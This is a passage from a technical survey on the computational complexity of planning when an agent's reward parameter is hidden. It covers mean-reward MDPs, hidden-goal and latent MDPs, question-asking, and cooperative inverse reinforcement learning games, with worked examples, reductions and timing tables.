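Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the theorem to a robot that first watches a person and then works alone, in what they call the deployment phase. The robot gets no further evidence about θ in this phase, so its best policy is the optimal policy for the mean-reward MDP under the belief it has already formed.

In their example, a person wants office supplies and a robot helps make them. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot can't see. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each.

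The robot starts with a uniform prior. Suppose it knows that the person makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if θ is above 2/3, and one of each otherwise. If it sees two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75 on average. The other cases work the same way:

| What the person makes | Mean of θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips |
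|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no demonstration) | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| Two staples | 1/6 | **75** | 50 | 15 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 |
| Two paperclips | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | **75** |

Without a demonstration, the robot earns 50 on average. With one, it earns 75 two-thirds of the time and 50 otherwise, an average of 66.7. A robot that knew θ exactly would earn 67.8, so a single human action recovers almost all of the loss. (The person follows a fixed policy here and doesn't adapt it to teach the robot.)

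The table also shows that the best plan can be easy to find and still perform poorly. A robot with no demonstration plans optimally given what it knows, but it earns 17.8 less than one that knows θ.

The robot's best plan may not be the best one for any particular value of θ, either. Suppose the robot believes that θ is 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45. Making 90 paperclips has an expected value of 49.5 and making 50 of each has an expected value of 50, so the robot should make 50 of each, even though it would choose differently if it knew θ.

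### Large and continuous sets of rewards

The paperclip game has infinitely many possible values of θ, but the robot needs only their mean. The mean is enough whenever the reward is linear in θ. If θ is a list of weights and R(s, a, θ) = φ(s, a) · θ for a list of features φ(s, a), the average reward is φ(s, a) · E[θ], where E[θ] is the list of average weights. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses the same fact to choose a decision when a user's utilities can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

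A person with 100 yes-or-no preferences, for example, has one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible values of θ. If each preference adds its own amount to the reward, the planner needs only 100 probabilities. This is true even if the preferences are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

If the reward isn't linear in θ, the planner has to average the rewards rather than the parameters. Suppose θ is the time a person wants their tea brewed, either two minutes or six with equal probability, and any other time gives no reward. The mean of θ is four minutes, which gives no reward in either case.

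Calculating the average exactly can then be difficult. If θ consists of 100 random bits and an action earns 1 when they satisfy a given formula, the action's average reward is the fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations that satisfy the formula. Counting the satisfying combinations is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

Sampling gives a good approximation if the planner can draw values of θ from its belief. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on the error of an average) implies that about 66,000 samples are enough to estimate all 2,800 of the office robot's average rewards to within 0.01, with 99% probability. This number of samples doesn't depend on the size of Θ.

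Small errors in the averages have a limited effect on the plan's value. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) extends the mean-reward theorem to infinite state spaces and shows that if every estimate is within δ of the true average, planning with the estimates loses at most 2Hδ over H steps. The errors can overrate the chosen policy by at most Hδ and underrate the best policy by at most Hδ. Over 20 steps with δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4 out of a possible total of 20.

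Averaging requires all the candidate rewards to be on a common scale. Doubling every reward for a coffee drinker leaves that person's ranking of drinks unchanged, but it raises the average reward for serving coffee from 0.4 to 0.8, so the assistant should now serve coffee instead of tea. Boutilier (2003) examines this sensitivity to scale and the conditions under which averaging utilities leads to sensible decisions. The theorem assumes a given scale, so whoever writes R(s, a, θ) has to decide how much one person's satisfaction counts relative to another's.

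### Where the argument stops working

An agent that can't see the whole state can still average the rewards over θ, as long as the observations don't depend on θ. The proof is the same, with observations added to the trajectory. Averaging removes θ but leaves an ordinary POMDP, in which planning is still PSPACE-complete.

The theorem applies to the formula game only in the version with exponentially many states, where the visible state stores every variable's value. In that version, the average reward at the end is the negative of the fraction of false clauses.

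Another condition is that θ must not affect the transitions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies the problem of finding one policy with a good weighted average return over several MDPs. If the MDPs differ only in their rewards, the planner can average the rewards and solve a single MDP efficiently, but the problem is NP-hard if the transitions differ as well. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that a closely related problem is NP-complete even with a horizon of three steps. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best average greater than 7/8. The policies in that proof ignore earlier states, so the difficulty is to find a good compromise between the MDPs. An agent with memory could also use the transitions to learn which MDP it is in.

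The proof also fails if even one action produces a signal that depends on θ. If the assistant can ask its question again, for example, the probability of a trajectory includes the probability of the answer, which depends on θ, so P(τ | π) becomes P(τ | π, θ). The reward can then no longer be averaged over θ separately from the trajectory's probability. Schwarzer and colleagues' version of the proof justifies that separate averaging by treating the reward and the trajectory as independent.

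The error can be large. With truthful answers, the plan of asking and then serving whatever the person names is worth 0.8. In the mean-reward MDP, the assistant hears "tea" with probability 0.6 and earns 0.6 for serving it, and it hears "coffee" with probability 0.4 and earns 0.4, so the plan appears to be worth 0.36 + 0.16 − 0.2 = 0.32. This calculation ignores that the assistant serves coffee only to people who want it. An assistant that relied on it would never ask, because in the mean-reward MDP asking lowers the total reward by 0.2 and doesn't change the reward for serving either drink.

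A single yes-or-no question doesn't make planning hard, though. The assistant can add the question's status ("not asked", "yes" or "no") to the visible state and use the average reward under the matching belief. This only triples the number of states. With 20 different questions, there are 3²⁰ possible combinations of statuses, about 3.5 billion.

Hiding the reward therefore makes planning harder only when the agent can learn about θ as it acts, because it then has to choose what to find out and plan for every answer it might get. Chajewska and colleagues describe the full value of information, which accounts for all future combinations of questions and answers, as intractable. Their method instead picks the question that would help most if it were the last one asked.

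Boutilier points out that this shortcut can fail when no single answer would change the decision, and models the choice of questions as a POMDP whose hidden state, the user's utility function, never changes. Suppose an assistant has to seat two guests, who should sit together if they support the same team and apart if they don't. Each guest is equally likely to support either of two teams. The right seating earns a reward of 1, and each question subtracts 0.2. Guessing has an expected reward of 0.5. Asking one guest leaves the chance of being right at one half, so it lowers the expected reward to 0.3. Asking both guarantees the right seating and raises the expected reward to 0.6, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead will guess without asking either guest.

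## Why a hidden reward is hard when signals reveal it

A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make planning hard. An assistant with 20 possible questions faces billions of combinations of answers, but the office robot also has an astronomical number of policies, and value iteration quickly finds the best one. To prove hardness, researchers have to turn a problem like QSAT into an assistant's planning problem. They have done this for signals from a person's actions, answers to questions, and changes in the world. In each case, the signals come from a fixed rule that the agent knows, so the person neither plans nor tries to teach.

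### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) prove hardness when the signals are a person's actions, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. In a hidden-goal MDP, the assistant and the person take turns, one action each, and the assistant sees everything except the person's goal. The assistant knows the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action for every state and goal, but the policy doesn't have to be good. Both the reward and the transitions may depend on the goal.

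If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP in which the person's responses are part of the transitions. Because it doesn't know the goal, it faces one of several MDPs, one for each possible goal, and doesn't know which.

Fern and Tadepalli proved that the threshold problem for hidden-goal MDPs is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has only one possible outcome once the goal is fixed. Deterministic POMDPs are only NP-complete. The difference arises because the person in a hidden-goal MDP may choose at random even when the world is deterministic. If the person's policy were deterministic too, the problem would be in NP.

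### Clauses as goals

The proof again turns a formula into a game. The earlier example was "there exists an x such that for every y there exists a z such that (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z)". In its game, the person's goal is to make one particular clause true, and each of the three clauses is the goal with probability 1/3. The assistant sets x. The person then sets y to true or false with equal probability, whatever the goal is, and the assistant sets z. The reward is 1 if the person's clause is true at the end and 0 otherwise.

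The state holds only the next variable to set and a flag for whether the person's clause is already true. With three variables, there are at most 2 × 4 = 8 states, however many clauses the formula has. The threshold is an expected reward of 1. If the assistant couldn't see the flag, it could reach this threshold exactly when the formula is true, for the same reason as in the 1987 proof.

In a hidden-goal MDP, however, the assistant sees the flag and can learn about the goal from it. For example, if it sets x to true and the flag stays off, the goal can't be "x or y". Fern and Tadepalli note only that the assistant gets no useful feedback until it is too late, but the full argument is short.

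Seeing the flag gives the assistant no advantage. Once the flag is on, the assistant has secured the reward and its remaining choices don't matter, so it only has to plan for histories in which the flag has stayed off. There is exactly one such history for each sequence of choices by the person, so an assistant that can't see the flag can follow the same plan. If the plan makes the person's clause true at some point, both assistants win, because they have made the same choices up to then. If the plan never makes it true, the flag never comes on, so both make the same choices to the end and lose.

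In the false version of the example, the assistant sets z before the person sets y. After setting x to true and seeing the flag stay off, the assistant knows that the goal is either "not y or z" or "y or not z". It still has to set z without knowing y, and its best expected reward is 5/6, the same as without the flag.

Transitions in this proof depend on the goal, because setting x to true turns the flag on for some goals and not for others. Fern and colleagues call goal-dependent transitions less intuitive than goal-dependent rewards, but allow them partly because they are a convenient way to model communication by the person.

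The proof can do without it. Suppose that the state also records the latest value set, and that the person nods as soon as their clause is true. The flag then records only whether the person has nodded, and the reward of 1 comes when a value first makes the clause true. The person's actions and the reward depend on the goal, but the transitions don't, and the argument about the flag still applies. (This variant is a derivation from the published proof, not a published theorem.)

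### Assistants that only make suggestions

Fern and Tadepalli describe their hard instances as "quite pathological" compared with what a real assistant would encounter. In these instances, the person flips coins that have nothing to do with the goal, whereas people usually act in ways that reveal what they want. They attribute the difficulty of the general model to the fact that the person may behave badly without help, may ignore useful help, and may be worse off because of the assistant.

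Helper-action MDPs exclude all three. Before each of the person's actions, the assistant suggests one, for instance by opening a door or offering a shortcut to a folder. If the suggested action is acceptable for the person's goal, the person takes it and the assistant earns 1. Otherwise the person does something else, and the assistant earns nothing but causes no harm. An assistant that knew the goal would have every suggestion accepted. Any other assistant's regret, meaning how much less it earns, is therefore the number of its suggestions that the person rejects.

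Even this problem is PSPACE-complete. In the proof, the coin flips come from the world instead of the person. The person accepts every suggested value except possibly the last, which they accept only if their clause is true. With k "there exists" variables, an expected reward of k is possible exactly when the formula is true.

Planning becomes easy if only one action is acceptable for each state and goal. The person's next action is then the same whatever the assistant suggests, so a suggestion can't affect the next state or what the assistant learns. The assistant should always suggest the action the person is most likely to take. This works even if the world is random, and it takes polynomial time per decision.

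If the world is deterministic as well, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret is also easy to find. Suppose a person is looking for one of eight folders. If the folders are at the ends of a balanced binary tree, the person makes three choices and an unlucky assistant may guess all three wrong, so the worst-case regret is three. If each level instead has one final folder and one branch leading deeper, the assistant can keep suggesting the deeper branch. The person's first refusal reveals the folder, so the worst-case regret is only one. Fern and Tadepalli showed that the lowest worst-case regret always equals the tree's rank, which an algorithm can compute from the leaves upwards. A leaf has rank 0. Any other node takes the highest rank among its children, plus 1 if at least two children share it.

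Several actions may be acceptable for the same goal. In one of the test problems, a person walks through a grid of rooms while the assistant opens doors, and two routes are often equally short. If the world is deterministic and the number of acceptable actions is at most a constant k, minimising the worst-case regret is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a good policy is small enough to write down. An accepted suggestion leaves one way to continue for each goal, a rejected one leaves at most k, and the best policy never has more than log₂|G| rejections, where |G| is the number of goals. The policy tree therefore has at most |G|^(1 + log₂ k) leaves, which is 256 for 16 goals and k = 2. Minimising the expected regret is also NP-hard, but Fern and Tadepalli only conjectured that it is in NP.

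### Choosing which questions to ask

The signals in the hidden-goal proof are almost useless to the assistant, but planning is still hard when signals are informative and the agent can choose among them. Conitzer and Sandholm showed this in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003). In their state disambiguation problem, an agent asks up to N questions to identify the true θ in Θ. It earns u(θ) if it identifies θ with certainty and nothing otherwise. Each possible answer is consistent with some values of θ and rules out the others. If several answers to a question are consistent with the true θ, the agent receives one of them uniformly at random.

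Their example is a robot that comes to a gap in the floor. The gap is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Recognising a staircase is worth 2, because the robot can climb down, and recognising a hole is worth 1, because the robot can jump over it. A canyon is worth nothing, and acting on a wrong guess destroys the robot. It has three tests:

| Test | "Yes" is consistent with | "No" is consistent with |
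|---|---|---|
| Is the robot inside a building? | staircase | staircase, hole, canyon |
| Does a dropped object audibly land? | staircase, hole | hole, canyon |
| Can the robot walk around the gap? | staircase, hole | staircase, hole, canyon |

The robot's best first test depends on how many tests it has time for. If it has time for only one, it should check whether it is in a building, since no other test can identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two different tests, it should drop an object first, then check for a building if it hears a landing and try to walk around if it doesn't. This plan identifies a staircase half the time and a hole a quarter of the time, for an expected value of 1/3 × (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/4) = 5/12. Any plan that starts with a different test is worth at most 1/3.

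Conitzer and Sandholm proved that state disambiguation is PSPACE-hard. They reduce from stochastic satisfiability, a relative of QSAT in which the agent and a fair coin take turns setting variables, and the problem is to decide whether the agent can make the formula true with probability at least 1/2. In the constructed problem, Θ contains one candidate for each clause and a special candidate b. The agent sets each of its variables to true or false by choosing between two questions. If b is the true candidate, the chosen question has two equally likely answers, which represent the results of the next coin flip. The answer rules out the candidate for every clause that the new values make true. At the end, the agent is certain of b exactly when the values have satisfied all the clauses. Some further candidates, which are extremely valuable to identify, force the agent to ask about the variables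 in order.

The agent's only goal in this problem is to learn about θ, so the objection that the signals are useless doesn't apply. The problem is still artificial, because the agent gets no credit for being nearly certain.

Conitzer and Sandholm's hardness result weakens to NP-hardness if the answers are not random, so that each θ allows only one answer to each question. For example, a caterer may serve a dish only after confirming that a guest has none of 30 possible allergies. Each question covers a group of foods, and the caterer needs groups that together cover all 30. Deciding whether M groups are enough is the set-cover problem, which is NP-complete. Disambiguation with one answer per question for each θ is also in NP, because it is a deterministic POMDP.

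### Hidden models of the world

Signals may also come from the world itself. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) studied how to protect the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird in northern Australia. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four possible measures. The manager can observe the population but doesn't know which model is right. The paper calls this a hidden-model MDP, and other authors call it a latent MDP. The true MDP comes from a finite set and stays the same throughout, and the MDPs in the set may differ in their transitions and rewards.

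Chadès and colleagues state that the threshold problem over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, and give a reduction from state disambiguation. In the reduction, the hidden model is θ, the actions are the questions, and the visible state is the latest answer. In the last step the agent guesses θ. A correct guess earns u(θ), and a wrong one loses the largest utility of any candidate. Chadès and colleagues say this penalty gives an agent that hasn't identified θ an expected value of at most 0.

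The penalty for a wrong guess is too small to stop the agent from guessing before it is certain. If every utility is 1 and the agent is 90% sure, guessing is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas the same belief is worth 0 in state disambiguation. This difference can change the answer to the threshold problem. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the assistant may ask one question. A tea drinker always answers "either", and a coffee drinker answers "either" or "coffee" with equal probability. The assistant becomes certain only if it hears "coffee", which has probability 1/4, so the value in state disambiguation is 1/4. In the hidden-model MDP, the assistant can also guess "tea" after hearing "either". That guess is right with probability 2/3, so it is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and the total value is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2. With a threshold of 1/2, the answer is no for the original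 problem and yes for the constructed one.

The reduction needs both a larger penalty and an option to abstain, worth 0. Without that option, the agent has to guess in the last step, so an agent that is still uncertain would suffer a large expected loss where state disambiguation gives it 0. To set the penalty, suppose each question has at most K answers. With a uniform prior, any candidate that is still possible after N questions has at least 1/Kᴺ times the probability of the one the agent wants to guess. A penalty of Kᴺ times the largest utility therefore makes every uncertain guess worth at most 0. For 20 questions with four answers each, Kᴺ is about 1.1 trillion, which takes only 13 digits to write, so the reduction is still fast.

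The reduction gives each consistent answer a probability of 1 divided by the total number of answers, so the probabilities don't add up to 1 when θ rules some answers out. Dividing by the number of consistent answers instead fixes this.

A hidden-goal MDP becomes a hidden-model MDP if the person's policy is treated as part of the transitions and the visible state records the person's last action, so Fern and Tadepalli's proof for hidden-model MDPs already covers it. In *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, Zhou, Wang and Du (2023) credit the PSPACE-hardness of latent MDPs to Steimle and colleagues (2021), and add that just storing an optimal policy can take exponential space.

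Hidden transitions are enough to make planning hard, even if the agent knows the reward. *An Introduction to Multi-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin, 2026) surveys models in which the agent must reach a known target and only the transitions are uncertain. Deciding whether the agent can reach the target with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete, again by a reduction from QSAT. The answer doesn't depend on the prior as long as every candidate set of transitions has some probability, because a policy that succeeds with probability 1 on average must also succeed with probability 1 under each candidate. For any fixed number of candidates, the question can be decided in polynomial time.

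### When received rewards are the only signal

Suppose now that θ affects only the reward, but the agent sees each reward it receives. A website's operator, for example, may know how the pages link together but not what kind of visitor has arrived, and can infer this from which pages the visitor likes. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues call this a reward-mixing MDP in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (2021).

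The agent may have to remember all its past rewards. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (2022) gives an example in which each reward is 0 or 1 and, if the agent has played correctly, every sequence of rewards before the last step is equally likely. The best last action depends on whether the number of zeros so far is even or odd, so an agent missing even one reward would have no information about which action is best.

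These papers are mainly about learning an unknown model from experience. Kwon and colleagues give the learned model to an approximate planning algorithm, and *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022), which studies the single-state version, assumes that a planner is available. The argument below derives how hard exact planning is from the results above, but it is not a theorem from these papers.

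The idea is to replace answers with payments. In the tea-or-coffee example, suppose that asking brings the assistant a payment instead of a spoken answer. The payment has size 1 if the person wants tea and size 2 if the person wants coffee. A fair coin decides whether it is positive or negative, and the usual 0.2 for asking is deducted either way. The average payment is −0.2 whatever the person wants, but the size of each payment reveals the person's preference. An assistant that sees the payment therefore does as well as one that hears a truthful answer, and earns 0.8 on average.

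The same encoding works for any set of questions. If the k-th answer to a question has probability p under θ, the agent receives +k with probability p/2 and −k with probability p/2. Each question then has an average reward of 0 under every θ, and the agent's belief changes exactly as it would after observing the answer directly. Applying this encoding to the repaired version of state disambiguation gives a problem in which only the reward depends on θ and planning is PSPACE-hard. The problem is also in PSPACE because it is a POMDP whose observations include the reward.

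If the agent couldn't see the payments, the mean-reward theorem would apply and the problem would be in P. The two versions differ only in whether the agent sees the payments.

Kwon and colleagues' model doesn't allow random signs, because every reward is 0 or 1. The average of such a reward determines its whole distribution, so a single reward can't carry information without also changing the expected reward. A pair of rewards can carry information while their sum stays fixed, which allows a direct reduction from QSAT. For a formula with m clauses, let θ be drawn uniformly from the m clauses and "none". The agent sets the "there exists" variables, and coin flips that it can see set the others. After each variable is set, the agent receives two rewards. They are 1 then 0 if θ is a clause that the new value makes true, and 0 then 1 otherwise, so they always sum to 1. At the end, the agent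 can bet that θ is "none", which gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, or decline and receive 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Betting is better than declining only if "none" has a probability above 1/2. A payment of 1 followed by 0 proves that θ is a clause, so the agent should decline. If that has never happened, the remaining candidates are "none" and every clause that is still false, all equally likely. A single false clause already brings the probability of "none" down to 1/2, so betting gains something only when all the clauses are true. With n variables, the best expected total is

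n + 1/2 + p / (2(m + 1)),

where p is the highest probability with which the agent can make every clause true. The formula is true exactly when p = 1. In the three-clause example the best total is 3.625, and if the agent has to set z before y it falls to 3.5625. Hidden rewards can therefore make exact planning PSPACE-hard without large penalties, random signs or uncertain transitions. The difference in value may be tiny, however, so the argument says little about how hard it is to find a nearly optimal plan.

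If the agent sets all the variables itself, the same construction encodes satisfiability, and the problem is NP-complete once a guaranteed reward of 1/2 replaces the final coin flip. It is in NP because nothing is random after θ is drawn.

| What carries the signal | What depends on θ | Complexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reward | In P | Published |
| A visible flag, with a person who acts at random | Transitions and reward | PSPACE-complete, even with deterministic transitions | Published |
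| A person's nods | Person's actions and reward | PSPACE-complete | Derivation |
| Accepted and rejected suggestions | Person's actions and transitions | PSPACE-complete | Published |
| The same, with one acceptable action per state and goal | Person's actions and transitions | Best suggestion in polynomial time | Published |
| The same, with a few acceptable actions, a deterministic world and worst-case regret as the score | Person's actions and transitions | NP-complete | Published |
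| Answers to questions, several possible for each θ | Answers and reward | PSPACE-complete | Published hardness, repaired reduction |
| Answers to questions, one possible for each θ | Answers and reward | NP-complete | Published hardness, derived membership in NP |
| Changes in the visible state | Transitions, with or without the reward | PSPACE-complete | Published |
| Received rewards | Reward | PSPACE-complete | Derivation |
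| Received rewards, with nothing random after the draw of θ | Reward | NP-complete | Derivation |

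## Planning jointly with a human who knows the reward

People often change their actions to make themselves understood. Someone who wants soup might start with the tomatoes, because a helper who sees this will know that the meal isn't a sandwich. A hidden-goal MDP can't represent this choice, because the person in it follows a fixed policy. If the person plans too, there are two policies to find, and the best choice for each depends on the other.

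### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this situation as a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. A human and a robot act in the same world, with transition probabilities T(s, h, r, s′), where h is the human's action and r is the robot's. The starting state and the reward parameter θ are drawn from a known prior, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions simultaneously and then see what the other did. Both receive the same reward R(s, h, r, θ), and the transitions don't depend on θ. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward, assuming the players can agree on it before the human learns θ.

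In such a pair, the person may give up some reward to teach the robot. In the office-supplies example, where a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, although 50 of each item would be worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, so the pair loses 0.02 on the person's items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the person should do this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. With this rule, the two players earn 69.27 on average, compared with 69.00 if the person never teaches and 69.28 if the robot knows θ.

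### Why teams are harder to plan for

A CIRL game is a special case of a decentralised POMDP, in which several agents share one reward but each receives its own observations. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that the threshold problem for decentralised POMDPs is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

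Planning for a team is harder than solving an ordinary POMDP because the agents' choices depend on one another. A single agent can work out what to do after one history without deciding what it would have done after another. An agent in a team doesn't know what its partner has seen, so its best action depends on what the partner would do after every history the partner might have had. The partner's choices depend on the agent's in the same way. The number of policies doesn't explain the difference, because by Amato's count the number of policy pairs for two identical agents is only the square of the number of policies for one.

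Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a tiling problem, which is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill an n × n board without breaking rules about which types may be neighbours. The input gives n in binary, so the board can be exponentially larger than its description. The proof constructs a game in which two agents each privately receive the coordinates of a random square, one bit at a time, and name a tile for it. The agents then repeat their coordinates. They lose if their squares are neighbours and their tiles break a rule, or if they received the same square and named different tiles.

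An agent that saw both squares could name two compatible tiles. Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of never losing only if they have agreed on a tiling of the whole board. For n = 1,024, the game lasts 44 steps, but the agents have to agree on a tile for each of more than a million squares.

The game's state can't store each agent's full coordinates, because there would then be exponentially many states. Instead, it stores one randomly chosen bit of each agent's coordinates, which only the other agent sees. An agent that misreports its square risks a penalty because it doesn't know which bit the game will check.

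The human in a CIRL game also has private information, but it is a single value that never changes. The robot and the human both observe everything else.

### Replacing two players with one coordinator

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to turn the game into a single-agent POMDP, following a method that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. The agent is an imaginary coordinator that sees the state and the past actions, which both players also see. At each step, it chooses an action for the robot and a rule δ for the human, which assigns a human action to every possible θ. The human takes the action that δ assigns to the true θ. The coordinator sees this action and updates its belief about θ.

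In a kitchen, for example, the coordinator might tell the human to add tomatoes if the meal is soup and bread if it is a sandwich. If the human adds bread, the coordinator learns that the meal is a sandwich. If the rule had been to add bread in both cases, the same action would have revealed nothing. The robot's next belief therefore depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action the human takes, which *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes as a distinctive feature of these games.

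The new POMDP has the same |S| · |Θ| hidden states as before, but far more actions. With A_R for the robot's actions and A_H for the human's, the coordinator has

|A_R| · |A_H|^|Θ|

combinations to choose from. With five actions each and ten reward parameters, that is 5 × 5¹⁰ = 48,828,125 at every step.

The reduction implies that there is an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the state and its belief, and the human's depends only on those and θ. The human sometimes needs the belief to act optimally, although *AssistanceZero* cites Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for the stronger claim that the human's policy can ignore it. Suppose a human wants one of four drinks and can press either of two buttons, twice, while the visible state stays the same. The four possible sequences of presses are enough to identify the drink. But a human whose choice depends only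 on the state and the drink can't reliably press one button first and the other afterwards, so the robot will sometimes serve the wrong drink.

### Why polynomial memory is still enough

POMDP planning is in PSPACE, but this doesn't immediately settle the question for CIRL games. The coordinator's POMDP can be exponentially larger than the description of the game, because a table of its actions would list every rule. Depth-first search avoids writing out this table. It keeps a weight w(θ) for each θ, which starts as the prior probability, and computes

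Wₙ(s, w) = max over r and δ of [ Σ w(θ) · R(s, δ(θ), r, θ) + Σ T(s, h, r, s′) · Wₙ₋₁(s′, w_h) ].

The first sum runs over θ and the second over h and s′. The weights w_h equal w for every θ to which the rule assigns h, and 0 elsewhere. There may be millions of rules, but each is a list of |Θ| actions, and the search can try them one at a time, reusing the same memory. The threshold problem for CIRL games with a finite horizon is therefore in PSPACE.

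The equation also shows that a human who plans can make the robot's beliefs simpler. Each action by such a human rules out some values of θ and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. With ten values, the robot can hold at most 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different beliefs, one for each set of values that may remain. If the human acts at random, the robot may have a new belief after every step. A planner for a CIRL game can fill in a table with one entry for each combination of state, remaining set and step. This takes polynomial time for any fixed number of reward parameters, but the time grows exponentially with |Θ|. This result is a derivation, not a published theorem.

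### A faster backup

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through the human's rules by changing the backup step in value iteration.

A plan for the robot consists of an action r and, for each human action h, a shorter plan to continue with. Let α_h(s, θ) be the value of that shorter plan. Once the robot's plan is fixed, a human who knows θ can calculate what each of her own actions is worth and take the best one. The value of the longer plan is then

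α(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + max over h of Σ T(s, h, r, s′) · α_h(s′, θ),

where the sum runs over s′. (Here the reward depends only on the state and θ, as in their model, and later rewards count in full.)

The equation maximises over the human's actions separately for each θ, which relies on the human's full information. A human who couldn't tell two hidden states apart would have to take the same action in both, so the planner couldn't maximise over them separately. With five human actions and ten reward parameters, the planner compares 50 action values for each visible state and robot plan, instead of 9,765,625 rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal and that the time and memory for one backup fall by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

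They tested the method on a cooking game with two ingredients. At each step, the human and the robot could each add one ingredient or nothing, and they earned 1 if they completed the recipe the human wanted. These were the times for exact planning in 2018, on a machine with 16 GB of memory:

| Possible recipes | Standard backup | Modified backup |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
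| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The modified method was about 60 times as fast as the standard one with two recipes and 3,500 times as fast with three. The theorem accounts for only factors of 9 and 27, since each player had three actions. The rest of the gain probably comes from repeating the backup, because the plans avoided in one backup would have generated many more in the next. With a third ingredient, the modified method took five seconds, while the standard one hadn't finished after two hours.

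The same change helped a planner that estimates values by simulating random futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, its average reward after 30,000 simulations rose from 0.43 to 0.63, although results varied widely between runs.

In the solutions, the human taught the robot without being instructed to. In one game the possible meals were a sandwich, made of meat and bread, and a soup that also needed tomatoes. A human who wanted soup added tomatoes first. One who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn, which wasted time but let the robot infer that she didn't want soup. The robot always made the right meal. When the human acted as if she were alone and the robot inferred her goal from her actions, the pair made the wrong meal up to half the time.

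These results assume that both players know what each action signals. A robot can infer from a human's inaction that the human wants a sandwich only if it expects a human who wanted soup to have added tomatoes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that nobody can program a real person to follow the coordinator's policy. Malik and colleagues' method can also plan for imperfect humans, provided that the probability of each action depends on what the actions are worth. In their simulations, human-robot pairs made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human acted to teach the robot, even if the human made random errors. When the human didn't teach, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% with errors. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach robots in this way, but Malik and colleagues call it very preliminary.

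The modified backup removes the human's rules, but the number of robot plans still grows with each step. If the human and the robot each have five actions, there are 5 robot plans for one step, 15,625 for two and about 4.7 × 10²¹ for three, before the planner discards any. Two lower bounds suggest that no method can avoid exponential growth in every game, though both are derivations rather than published theorems.

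### Choosing a code

In the simplest game that involves communication, the human sends one of k messages and the robot then takes one action. For example, a robot cook can make one of three dishes for a person who has one of six equally likely tastes. Dish A suits tastes 1 to 3, dish B suits tastes 4 to 6, and dish C suits tastes 2 to 5. The person can press one of two buttons, so k = 2. The reward is 1 if the dish suits the person and 0 otherwise.

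With two buttons, the robot can choose between at most two dishes. If these are A and B, the person can always get a suitable one, but if C is one of them, at least one taste has no suitable dish. Finding the best code therefore means finding the k actions that together suit as many values of θ as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. Any instance of it can be written as a two-step CIRL game, where the elements to cover are the values of θ and the sets are the robot's actions.

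All of the difficulty comes from choosing the two policies together. The robot can quickly find the best dish for each button if the person's code is fixed, and the person can quickly find the best button if the robot's responses are fixed. But improving each policy in turn may still fail to find the best pair. Suppose people with tastes 2 to 5 press the left button and the others press the right one. The robot's best response to the left button is C, and A is one of its best responses to the right button. Given these responses, nobody gains by pressing a different button, so the process stops with one taste unserved.

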